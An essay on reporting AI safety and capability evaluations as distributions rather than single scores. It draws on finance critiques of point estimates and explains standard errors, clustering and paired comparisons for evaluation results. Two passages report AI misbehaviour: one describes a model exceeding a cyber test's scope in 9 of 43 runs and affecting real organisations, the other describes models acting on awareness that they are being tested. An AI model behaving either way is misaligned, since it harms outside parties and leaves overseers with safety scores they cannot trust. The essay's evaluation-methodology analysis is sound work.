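# Reporting AI safety evaluations as distributions instead of single scores: what the finance critique of deterministic models gets right and where it stops

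## The finance critique of single-figure models, and what AI developers report

A deterministic model is a calculation that takes one assumed value for each input and returns one output. Financial analysts use such models to decide how much a family should save for college or whether a factory is worth building. For the factory, they enter one figure each for sales, costs and the interest rate. Since the 1960s, critics within finance have objected that the output is only a point estimate, a single figure for an uncertain quantity, and that it doesn't show how wrong it might be. They wanted analysts to report a distribution instead, which gives the possible values of the quantity and the probability of each.

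Companies that build AI models also publish single figures. A developer tests whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, or how often it gives harmful answers, and often reports the results as percentages. The developer then uses these results to argue that the model is safe enough to release. Some of these figures closely resemble the financial analyst's answer, while others are counts of what a model did on a test, which nobody had to assume. Whether the finance critique applies to a figure depends a good deal on which kind it is.

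### A small project valuation

Suppose a firm can buy a machine for $100,000. The analyst assumes sales of 1,000 units a year, a margin of $30 on each unit and a working life of five years, so the machine earns $30,000 a year. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and the analyst discounts it at 10 percent a year. The net present value, meaning what the project is worth today after its cost, is then

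−100,000 + 30,000/1.10 + 30,000/1.10² + … + 30,000/1.10⁵ = $13,724.

The figure is positive, so the firm buys the machine.

The analyst's calculation can be repeated with three of the inputs varying. Sales may be 800, 1,000 or 1,200 units, the margin $24, $30 or $36, and the life three, five or seven years. If each input's three values are equally likely and the inputs are independent, there are 27 combinations to average, few enough to calculate them all. The results range from a loss of about $52,000 to a gain of about $110,000. Twelve lose money, three gain less than the analyst's $13,724, and twelve match or beat it. The standard deviation, a common measure of how far results typically lie from their average, is about $39,600, nearly three times the analyst's answer. The average result is $11,461, which is lower than the analyst's answer even though the analyst used the exact average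 of every input.

A real project has more inputs, each with many possible values, and nobody can list all the combinations by hand. In 1964, the management consultant David Hertz offered a solution in *Risk Analysis in Capital Investment* (reprinted in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1979). He recommended judging an investment by the probabilities of its various rates of return, using a procedure now called Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each uncertain input a distribution, draws one value at random from each, calculates the return, and repeats the process thousands of times. The results form a distribution of returns.

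Engelhard and Anderson (1983), in *A Method of Assessing Risk in Forestry Investments*, followed Hertz's steps for a hypothetical pine plantation. They asked experienced foresters for the likely range of planting and management costs, took growth rates from regional studies, and assumed a 5 percent chance of losing the plantation before it earned anything. The conventional calculation, which uses the most likely value for each input, gave a return of about 5.1 percent a year. The plantation returned at least that much in only 42.7 percent of 10,000 random draws. About 500 draws ended in a loss, and the rest returned between 2.1 and 7.9 percent.

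### The four complaints

Writers on the subject tend to run several objections together under the heading of "ignoring uncertainty". There are four, and they call for different remedies:

1. The output has no range, so a reader cannot tell what else might happen.
2. The variance of the output is unknown, so a reader cannot tell how likely the other outcomes are.
3. Nobody can see which assumption drives the result.
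4. Average inputs need not give the average output when the relation between them is not linear.

Analysts have long been able to supply the missing range simply by adding a best case and a worst case. Hopewell (1997), in *Decision Making Under Conditions of Uncertainty*, explained to fellow financial planners why this falls short. Extreme cases show what is possible but not how likely it is, and clients who see them tend to choose the worst case, which they usually cannot afford to fund. Hopewell's main example is a college fund. With costs of $15,000 a year in today's money, 8 percent inflation in those costs and a 6 percent discount rate, the standard calculation gives $71,671 as the amount to set aside. Hopewell then let both rates vary, with a standard deviation of one percentage point each. The parents now had a 50 percent chance of falling short with $71,671. To be 90 percent sure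 of having enough they needed $81,827, and to be almost certain, $106,888. The parents probably want the 90 percent figure, which a planner cannot work out from the best and worst cases alone.

Analysts use sensitivity analysis to find which assumption matters. They change one assumption at a time and see how far the result moves. The results for the machine are as follows.

| Input changed | Range | Value at low end | Value at high end | Difference |
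|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold a year | 800 to 1,200 | −$9,021 | $36,468 | $45,489 |
| Margin per unit | $24 to $36 | −$9,021 | $36,468 | $45,489 |
| Working life | 3 to 7 years | −$25,394 | $46,053 | $71,447 |

The firm should evidently spend its next hour of research on how long the machine will last. The table is informative only because each input moves across its own plausible range. Juhász (2020), in *Risk Analysis in Corporate Financial Modelling*, criticised the common practice of moving every input by the same percentage. An analyst who expects 3 percent inflation may think anything from 2 to 4 percent possible, a third either way, but trust a revenue forecast to within a tenth. Changing both inputs by 1 percent would show little about which could substantially alter the model's result. Juhász also warned that simulation can make it hard to separate the effects of individual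 inputs. A Monte Carlo run by itself therefore addresses the criticisms about range and variance better than the one about hidden assumptions.

NIST, the US standards agency, noted in 1988 that earlier official reports and standards on project evaluation had mainly given results as single values, as if every input were certain. More than thirty years later, Juhász found that almost none of the formulas in corporate finance took a distribution or a range as input.

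### Why average inputs can give the wrong average

The fourth complaint is that the single figure is often not the right average, so an analyst who accepts the first three complaints cannot always defend it as an average with the spread left off. Sam Savage (2002) named this problem in *The Flaw of Averages* and stated the rule that "plans based on assumptions about average conditions usually go wrong." He advised executives to ask for a distribution instead of a number.

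The clearest example is in *The Flaw of Averages*, the 2009 book in which Savage extended the argument. A marketing manager expects yearly demand for a new microchip to fall between 50,000 and 150,000 units, with an average of 100,000. The boss plans a production line that can make 100,000 units, puts the average demand into a spreadsheet, and gets a profit of $10 million. The firm earns less than that if demand is 80,000, but it earns no more if demand is 120,000, because it can make only 100,000 units. Its average profit is therefore below $10 million.

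We can calculate the size of the error if we also assume that every level of demand in the range is equally likely, that each unit sold brings in $200 above its own cost, and that the line costs $10 million a year to run.

- At average demand, the firm sells 100,000 units and earns 100,000 × $200 − $10 million = $10 million.
- Half the time demand is above 100,000, and the firm sells 100,000.
- Half the time demand is below 100,000, and the firm sells 75,000 on average.
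- Average sales are therefore ½ × 100,000 + ½ × 75,000 = 87,500 units.
- Average profit is 87,500 × $200 − $10 million = $7.5 million.

The boss's forecast of $10 million is $2.5 million higher than the average outcome, even though the marketing manager's figure for average demand was correct.

Jensen's inequality is the general result behind this. Write X for the uncertain input, f for the calculation, and E[ ] for the average of whatever is inside the brackets. If f is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards or flattens out as the plant's sales do, then

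E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X]).

In words, the average output is at most the output at the average input. If f is convex (bends upwards), the average output is at least that large. If f is a straight line, the two are equal. The machine has a milder form of the plant's problem because each extra year of life adds less to its present value than the year before, so the 27 results average $11,461 rather than $13,724. In a straight-line example from Hopewell's paper, the profit on a block of rental apartments is rent times the number rented, minus expenses. When Hopewell varied the number rented and the expenses, the average profit stayed at $2,500.

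Another example in Savage's book is relevant to AI because the outcome changes abruptly at a threshold. A river is equally likely to crest at 45 or 55 feet, and the dikes hold up to 50 feet. The average crest of 50 feet would do no damage, but the average damage is $1 billion, because half the time the river floods the town and does $2 billion of damage. A function with a jump like this is neither concave nor convex, so Jensen's inequality does not determine whether a single figure will be too low or too high. If the possible crests were 47 and 57 feet, a planner using the average of 52 feet would predict $2 billion of damage, although the average damage would still be $1 billion.

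### The case for the single figure

Lewellen and Long (1972) disputed the critique. *Simulation Versus Single-Value Estimates in Capital Expenditure Analysis* concluded that simulation was "at best, no better" than a single present value, and in one important respect markedly worse. Their argument relies on diversification. An investor who owns equal shares in a hundred independent machines like the one above faces a standard deviation of about $4,000 per machine instead of $39,600, because good and bad luck largely cancel. The investor still faces risks that projects share, such as a recession. On this view, the spread of one project's returns is irrelevant to its shareholders, and simulating that project alone doesn't show how its returns move with the others. Analysts should instead, they argued, discount the expected cash flows at the return investors demand from similar businesses, so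 that the discount rate accounts for the risk. *Probabilistic Approaches in Valuation*, a textbook chapter, reports that analysts usually do express an asset's riskiness as one number, such as a higher discount rate.

Mandel and Morse (1973), in a reply also titled *Simulation Versus Single-Value Estimates in Capital Expenditure Analysis*, pointed out that shareholders with diversified portfolios are unusual. A manager may lose a job over one failed project, and a town may lose its main employer. Neither can offset the loss elsewhere, so both need to know the project's own spread. Mandel and Morse also doubted that an analyst could use "similar" businesses to find the return investors demand when the product is new or one of a kind.

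Later opinion in finance leaned towards Lewellen and Long. *The Problems with Monte Carlo Simulation* (Nawrocki, 2001) listed several authors who advised using simulation sparingly, mostly where data or an exact formula are lacking. The argument from diversification seems strong for shareholders, but it helps little with severe harm from AI, since the people exposed to an attack or accident are in the same position as the town. It also doesn't answer the complaint about averages. Lewellen and Long told analysts to discount the *expected* cash flow, and the boss's spreadsheet gets the expected cash flow wrong for the microchip plant.

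Nawrocki's own objection is harder to dismiss. Someone has to choose the input distributions, and analysts typically choose bell curves with no correlation between inputs, which describe financial markets poorly. Advocates of simulation partly concede this. Engelhard and Anderson warned that their price ranges were best guesses, which makes the resulting probabilities subjective too. Hopewell calculated how much a retiree could spend in the first year with a 10 percent chance of running out of money within 25 years. The answer was $60,000 if investment returns followed a bell curve and about $50,000 if they were equally likely across a range. No data showed which shape was right. A distribution built from assumed inputs shows more of the uncertainty than a single figure does, but it still depends on those assumptions.

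### What AI developers report

AI developers run two main kinds of test related to harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or correcting a failed step in growing a virus. If the model correctly answers 140 of 200 questions, the developer reports a score of 70 percent. A safety evaluation measures how often a model behaves harmfully or helps with harm. If the model complies with 12 of 1,000 harmful requests, the developer reports a rate of 1.2 percent. The same model can produce both results, because a model that can do something dangerous may still refuse nearly every request to explain it.

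Developers publish such results in a system card, which some companies call a model card or model report. The card usually also gives the developer's judgement on whether the model has reached a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. Developers often define thresholds by what could happen in the world. A typical one might be that the model gives substantial help to a person with basic scientific training who is trying to make a biological weapon. No test score measures that directly, so somebody has to decide what score would count.

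The 70 percent and the 1.2 percent are measurements taken on a sample. Testers counted 140 correct answers and 12 harmful ones, then divided each count by its total. The figures are still uncertain, because another 200 questions on the same subject would have given a somewhat different count, and better prompts or more computing time might have done so too. But testers can use the marks on individual questions to estimate how much the score would vary with the choice of questions, and they can learn about the effects of prompts and computing time by running the test again. Hopewell had no comparable record for the next 25 years of investment returns.

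A risk claim is a statement about the chance or size of harm in the world, inferred from test results and further assumptions. Suppose the developer then claims that the model will contribute to fewer than one serious incident a year. It could base this on three numbers: 500 harmful requests a year from people able to act on the answer, a 1.2 percent chance that the model complies, and a 10 percent chance that a given answer leads to an incident. Multiplying them gives 0.6 incidents a year, but only the 1.2 percent comes from a test. If the number of requests could be anywhere from 100 to 2,500, and the chance that an answer leads to an incident anywhere from 2 to 50 percent, the result ranges from 0.024 incidents a year, or about one every 40 years, to 15 a year. Another 10,000 test requests would give a more precise estimate of the compliance rate but would barely narrow that range.

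This second calculation is a deterministic model in the financial analyst's sense, and all the complaints about hidden ranges and hidden assumptions apply to it directly. For a test score, they become questions about sampling and test conditions. The complaint about averages hardly applies to a plain score. A score is the average of many right-or-wrong marks, and averaging is a linear calculation, so it doesn't produce the kind of gap that cost the microchip plant $2.5 million. That gap can appear once the developer compares the score with a threshold, because the decision changes abruptly there, as the damage did at the top of the dikes.

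## How much uncertainty AI developers report now

AI developers sometimes give readers more than the single figure assumed in the finance critique. Some system cards include a margin of error with a result, and others give the count behind a percentage, which lets readers calculate a margin themselves. Developers seem much less willing to say what result would have changed their conclusion.

### Five things to record

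Anyone can check a system card by writing down five things for each headline figure:

1. The number of items, such as questions, requests or participants.
2. The number of runs, meaning how many times the model attempted each item.
3. Any interval, and what kind it is.
4. The test conditions, such as the tools, time and attempts allowed, and whether safeguards were on.
5. The comparison point, such as an earlier model or human experts.

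It is easy to confuse items with runs. Suppose one developer asks a model 200 questions once each, and another asks it 20 questions ten times each. If the model gives 140 right answers in both cases, both developers report 70 percent, but the second knows much less about how the model would do on other questions. When a developer reports the number of items but no interval, readers can calculate a rough one themselves, which they can't do from "70 percent" alone.

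Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4 gives an auditor many details to record about one safety test. Anthropic sent the model requests that clearly broke the company's usage rules, such as asking for help developing ransomware, and an automatic grader marked the replies. The model replied harmlessly 98.43 percent of the time (± 0.30%), compared with 98.96 percent (± 0.22%) for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic used tens of thousands of prompts for each model, in several languages, and gave separate results for extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer.

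That covers most of the list, but the table's caption doesn't define the ± sign. It could mean a standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance in sampling. Or it could mean a 95 percent confidence interval, a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples. The margin of a 95 percent interval is about twice the standard error. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 gave harmful replies slightly more often than Sonnet 3.7 (1.57 versus 1.04 percent). Assuming the two results are independent, two equally safe models would differ by that much only about once in 200 comparisons if the margins are 95 percent intervals. If the margins are standard errors, it would happen about once in six comparisons, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

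Elsewhere in the card, Opus 4's rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests in extended thinking is 0.02% (± 0.05%). Taken literally, that range starts below zero, which is impossible for a refusal rate.

### Figures for the newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable, so an auditor has to note which of them produced a safety result. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise from their system card. Participants had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help, then said whether they could have done it without the model. One scenario was on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another was on rare earths.

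The same card includes a figure for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. cheema (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness had affected the model's behavior.

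*GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post by noze, lists scores for OpenAI's model of the same name on several cybersecurity tests. One, SRE-Bench, tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The post's table also includes a result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which asked the earlier Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in some runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

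| Result | Source | Items or runs | Interval | Conditions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 replies harmlessly: 98.43% | Anthropic | Tens of thousands of prompts | ± 0.30%, type unclear | Several languages, with and without extended thinking | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 98.96% |
| Mythos 5 goes beyond the test's scope: 9 of 43 runs | Anthropic | 43 runs | – | Internet on, cyber safeguards off | – |
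| Participants who called the task impossible without Mythos 5.2: 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 | Mowshowitz | 16 people in each scenario | – | 16-hour limit | – |
| Mythos 5.2 acts on awareness of a test: 43% of transcripts | cheema | – | – | Score of 6 or more out of 10 | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench: 88.0% | noze | – | – | First attempt, without production safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.9% |

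A dash means that the item doesn't appear beside the figure in the source named. The developer may give it elsewhere.

Only the Opus 4 result has an interval. Readers can calculate one for the 9 of 43 runs, but only roughly for the 13 of 16 participants, because the participants worked in teams and their answers are not fully independent. A single changed answer would also move the participant result by about six percentage points.

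The 43 percent is closer to the bare score that the critique describes. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by seven points. If Anthropic scored 100 transcripts per model, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten, even if both models had the same underlying rate. With 2,000 transcripts per model, it would almost never occur by chance. A larger sample would not resolve cheema's other complaint, that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the safety scores in the card are too favourable by an unknown amount.

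Test conditions can matter far more than sampling error. Astra solved 88.0 percent of the SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four, so its failure rate fell from about one in eight to one in 125. noze also lists a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench and 39.0 percent on a version labelled June–August 2026. A confidence interval around the 100 percent score would not have predicted the lower one. Likewise, the 9 of 43 runs are not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and was testing the model without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic follows good practice by stating both conditions next to the count.

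OpenAI deserves similar credit for dating its changes. In a September 22 addition to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Without the note, a reader might compare Astra's original scores with a later model's scores on different tests.

Some of the figures in these cards are estimates. Graders of the Mythos 5.2 exercise judged that the participants' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5, but nobody tested this by doing the work without the model. The increase may also partly reflect more ambitious reports. The 15-day figure is much like the financial analyst's assumed inputs, and a reader would want to see how much the graders disagreed.

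Developers and outside testers also express uncertainty in words. In a summary for the Mythos 5.2 system card, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. "Unlikely" might mean a 5 percent chance or a 30 percent chance, and a reader planning for the possibility would treat those quite differently. METR is more exact about its evidence. It dates its observations to September 23 and says they rest on access to the model and on information from Anthropic. An earlier summary by METR (2026), on Mythos 5.1, lists ten business days of access and scores on 212 benchmarks supplied by Anthropic, so a reader can see that most of the evidence came from the company under review.

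### What would have changed the conclusion

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold, but wanted to know what higher score would have reached it. No report in the exercise had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If Anthropic had said beforehand that a 6 would reach the threshold, readers could see how far below it the reports fell. Without such a figure, they can't tell whether an interval around the result could have changed the conclusion.

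Uncertainty about a score matters less when a developer concludes that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top of OpenAI's scale. Enough clear successes can establish this, and it makes little difference whether the true SRE-Bench score is 85 or 91 percent. A developer who wants to show that a model falls short of a threshold has to consider whether its tests missed successes that the model is capable of.

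Anthropic had been fairly open about this problem in the Opus 4 system card. It had not determined that the model had reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could not clearly rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The card gives no probability that the model had reached the threshold.

### Three developers compared

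Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, systematically compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. They checked the chemical and biological tests in each report against STREAM, a reporting checklist that all three researchers had helped to write. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, and all three then settled the differences. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object.

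Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by some test in the three reports, but no single test met more than 11. One OpenAI laboratory-protocol test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19.

The three companies' reports also had different strengths. All three used a version of the same virology test. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but Google left out the human expert scores that the other two included. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Google's own chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it was performing at expert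 level.

Oddly, Anthropic's report gives error margins for the harmless-reply test, where tens of thousands of prompts make them small, but no labelled interval for the virology test. Its private test of bioweapons knowledge has only 33 questions, so each is worth about three percentage points. Anthropic published no example question from that test, so readers can't tell, even with an interval, whether a high score means the model can recall facts or plan an attack.

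None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave full details of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and training used to draw out what a model can do, and none said what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither explained what combination of results would have led to a different verdict. The gaps are partly understandable, since details might help attackers or competitors, and a company may prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than bind itself to a number. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers could show the sensitive details to an independent reviewer and publish a non-binding list of results that would signal higher risk. This compromise seems reasonable to me only if the list is published before the results.

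### Reviews of research papers

Two larger reviews cover academic work on AI testing, where practices may differ from developers'. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or requests) and found that 166, or 79 percent, used the share of passes or failures as their main or only measure.

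Some of the 79 percent may still have reported intervals, since a pass rate can have one, as the harmless-reply rate for Opus 4 did. Yu and colleagues write that benchmarks typically give point estimates without confidence intervals, but they don't say how many do. Their main objection is that researchers treat a pass rate as if it were the probability of harm and ignore how serious the harm would be. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels used.

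One of their examples shows how far a pass rate can be from a probability of harm. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm came up in 0.05 percent of queries and sexual content in 5.93 percent. Multiplying the failure rate by how common the requests are gives

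- self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or about one query in 90,000;
- sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 = 0.0090, or about one query in 110.

The failure rates differ by a factor of seven, and the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800. (The paper prints 0.0012 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.)

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 sets of results from research on whether hiring software treats groups fairly. In 21 of them (75 percent), the researchers gave only point estimates. The other seven included some measure of variability, but only four of those gave one for every result. The sample is small and limited to hiring, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google reports a bioweapons test.

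Wilson and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified job applicants whose names suggested they were white or Black men. For each job, they divided the lower group's selection rate by the higher group's. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory. The average ratio was 0.763 (95 percent confidence interval 0.759 to 0.768), but the ratios for individual jobs ranged from 0.042 to 1.0. An employer with one vacancy would learn little from the narrow interval, because it describes the average over thousands of rankings, not the spread between them. Hertz and the other finance critics were mostly asking for the spread.

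The choice of cut-off mattered even more. At 0.8, the model discriminated in 55.4 percent of cases (interval 54.1 to 56.7 percent). At 0.666, roughly the point at which a gap among 50 selected candidates becomes statistically significant, the figure fell to 20.7 percent (interval 19.7 to 21.8 percent). Both intervals are correct for the cut-off they use, but neither shows how much the result changes with a different cut-off.

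## Putting an interval on a test score

A score of 140 out of 200 becomes uncertain only when someone uses it to predict other answers, either to the same questions on another day or to questions that weren't on the test. So a developer who wants to report an interval first has to choose what the score should estimate.

### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model performs on the questions in a particular test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would perform on all questions like them. Both are uncertain because a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because the test's writers could have picked other questions. Two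 models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even though their generalised accuracy may be the same.

A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model is needs generalised accuracy, because someone trying to grow a virus will not ask the 200 questions on the test. Benchmark accuracy is enough for narrower jobs, such as checking whether an update has changed a model's answers to a fixed set of questions.

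A recent paper on phone agents, AI models that operate a smartphone for the user, shows what happens when a report doesn't state what its scores are meant to estimate. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stopped eight agents at 684 risky moments, such as a screen asking for payment, and recorded whether the next action was safe, unsafe or useless. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted safely 424 times (62.0 percent) and Claude Opus 4.6 396 times (57.9 percent). The paper gives no error bars for these rates because they are "exact corpus-level measurements on fixed evaluation sets."

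That is correct as a record of what the agents did, but it is not quite correct even for benchmark accuracy unless the agents would do the same thing every time. Tang and colleagues draw conclusions about phone agents at large, for example that an agent's general skill with phones is a poor guide to its safety. Those conclusions depend on generalised accuracy, so they need an interval.

### The standard error

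The basic formulas are old, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, brought them together for people who test language models. Miller's starting point is to treat the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If s is the average mark and n the number of questions, then

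SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ).

For 140 right answers out of 200, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval is

s ± 1.96 × SE,

which runs from 63.6 to 76.4 percent. If graders can award partial marks, the sample variance of the marks takes the place of s(1 − s).

The phone agents' counts give intervals of 58.4 to 65.6 percent for Gemini and 54.2 to 61.6 percent for Claude, which are probably too narrow. Tang and colleagues picked their cases from a pool of 736 to cover several kinds of risk, rather than drawing them at random, and all the cases come from Chinese Android apps. Very few AI tests are random samples from a population that anyone could list, so an interval like this is better read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

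### Questions that share a source

The formula also assumes the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, laboratory protocol or computer network. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get all the questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists already used:

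SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s)(sⱼ − s) ).

The sum covers every pair of different questions i and j in the same group, counted in both orders. When a model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. When the answers within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

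Miller calculated both versions of the standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, it nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of questions, so DROP was about as informative as a test with one-ninth as many independent questions.

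Before running a test, a developer can estimate the damage from a simpler rule for groups of equal size. The variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. If our 200 questions come in 40 groups of five and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3. The standard error rises from 3.2 to 5.6 points, and the interval widens to between 59 and 81 percent.

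In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked how well this works on real results. A small mathematics model answered school problems generated from templates, each of which can produce many versions of a problem. Across samples of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95 percent intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

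Clustering corrections had limited success. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to the clustered standard error, raised the coverage to 85 percent. On a coding test with all 40 tasks from one software project, the method's intervals never contained the right answer, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from answers to a separate set of problems. This gave ρ = 0.74, so the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points had to be multiplied by √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77, which gives 9.4 points, very close to the measured 9.2. Developers usually have results for earlier models on the same test, and on the coding test Qiu found that results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan for a typical new one.

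The correction worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten templates, intervals that should have contained the true score 95 percent of the time did so only 76 percent of the time. Developers who allow many attempts in a dangerous-capability evaluation should probably be somewhat suspicious of such intervals.

This requires knowing which questions belong together. Test authors usually know this, but a reader of a system card often doesn't. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) offers a way to guess the groups from how similarly the prompts are worded. It would be simpler for developers to print the number of groups next to the number of questions, as Miller recommends.

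### What repeated runs can and cannot do

Testers can make an interval narrower by adding questions or by asking the same questions again. These are not equally useful, because the variance of a score has two parts. Let x be a model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and suppose the model answers each of n questions K times. Then

variance of the score = ( variance of x between questions + average variance within a question / K ) / n.

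More runs shrink only the part within questions. More questions shrink both.

Miller illustrates this with a test on which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12. If the model's chance of success on a question is x, a single answer has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 across the test. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking six times cuts it by five-ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

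The same figures quantify the earlier comparison between the developer who asked 200 questions once and the one who asked 20 questions ten times.

| Design | Total answers | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, once each | 200 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 20 questions, 10 times each | 200 | 2.9 points | 7.1 points |
| 200 questions, 10 times each | 2,000 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
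| 20 questions, 100 times each | 2,000 | 0.9 points | 6.5 points |

Both developers know equally well how the model does on their own test, but the one with 20 questions knows half as much about how it would do on other questions. Collecting 1,800 more answers to the same 20 questions would hardly help. A developer who pooled all 2,000 answers and used n = 2,000 in the basic formula would report a standard error of about 1.1 points, but the correct figure for generalised accuracy is 6.5 points.

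The balance between the two parts varies a good deal from test to test. NIST compared two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about tables of data and one about whether an argument was logically valid. A group of models scored about 83 percent on average on both. The models were more consistent across repeated runs of each table problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. Extra runs would therefore narrow the interval more for the logic task, while extra questions would narrow it more for the table task.

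Some testers try to remove the variance within questions by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, a question the model normally gets right 60 percent of the time is always answered correctly at zero temperature, and one it gets right 40 percent of the time is always answered incorrectly. This moves the variance from within questions to between them, where repeated runs can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself, which goes from 67 to 75 percent in another of Miller's examples with no other change to the model.

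### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a new model is more capable than the last one. If the two models answered different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE(difference) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ).

If they answered the same questions, testers can do better by subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each question and working out the standard error of those differences. This gives the same result as

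SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B ),

where r is the correlation between the two models' marks. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so r is usually positive and the paired interval is narrower. It costs nothing extra, because the testers already have the marks.

Pairing could change the conclusion about the phone agents. Gemini acted safely 4.1 points more often than Claude. Without pairing, the interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 9.3 points, so the two might be equally safe. If the correlation r were 0.5, it would run from 0.4 to 7.8 points, and Gemini would be ahead. Readers can't calculate r from each agent's total, which is why Miller wants developers to publish the paired difference and the correlation alongside the two scores.

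Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a comparison needs. Suppose testers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of three points, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Suppose also that they know each model's exact chance of success on every question, that these chances are evenly spread as before, and that the correlation is 0.5. The variance of the paired differences is then 1/12, and

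n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/12) / 0.03² ≈ 727 questions.

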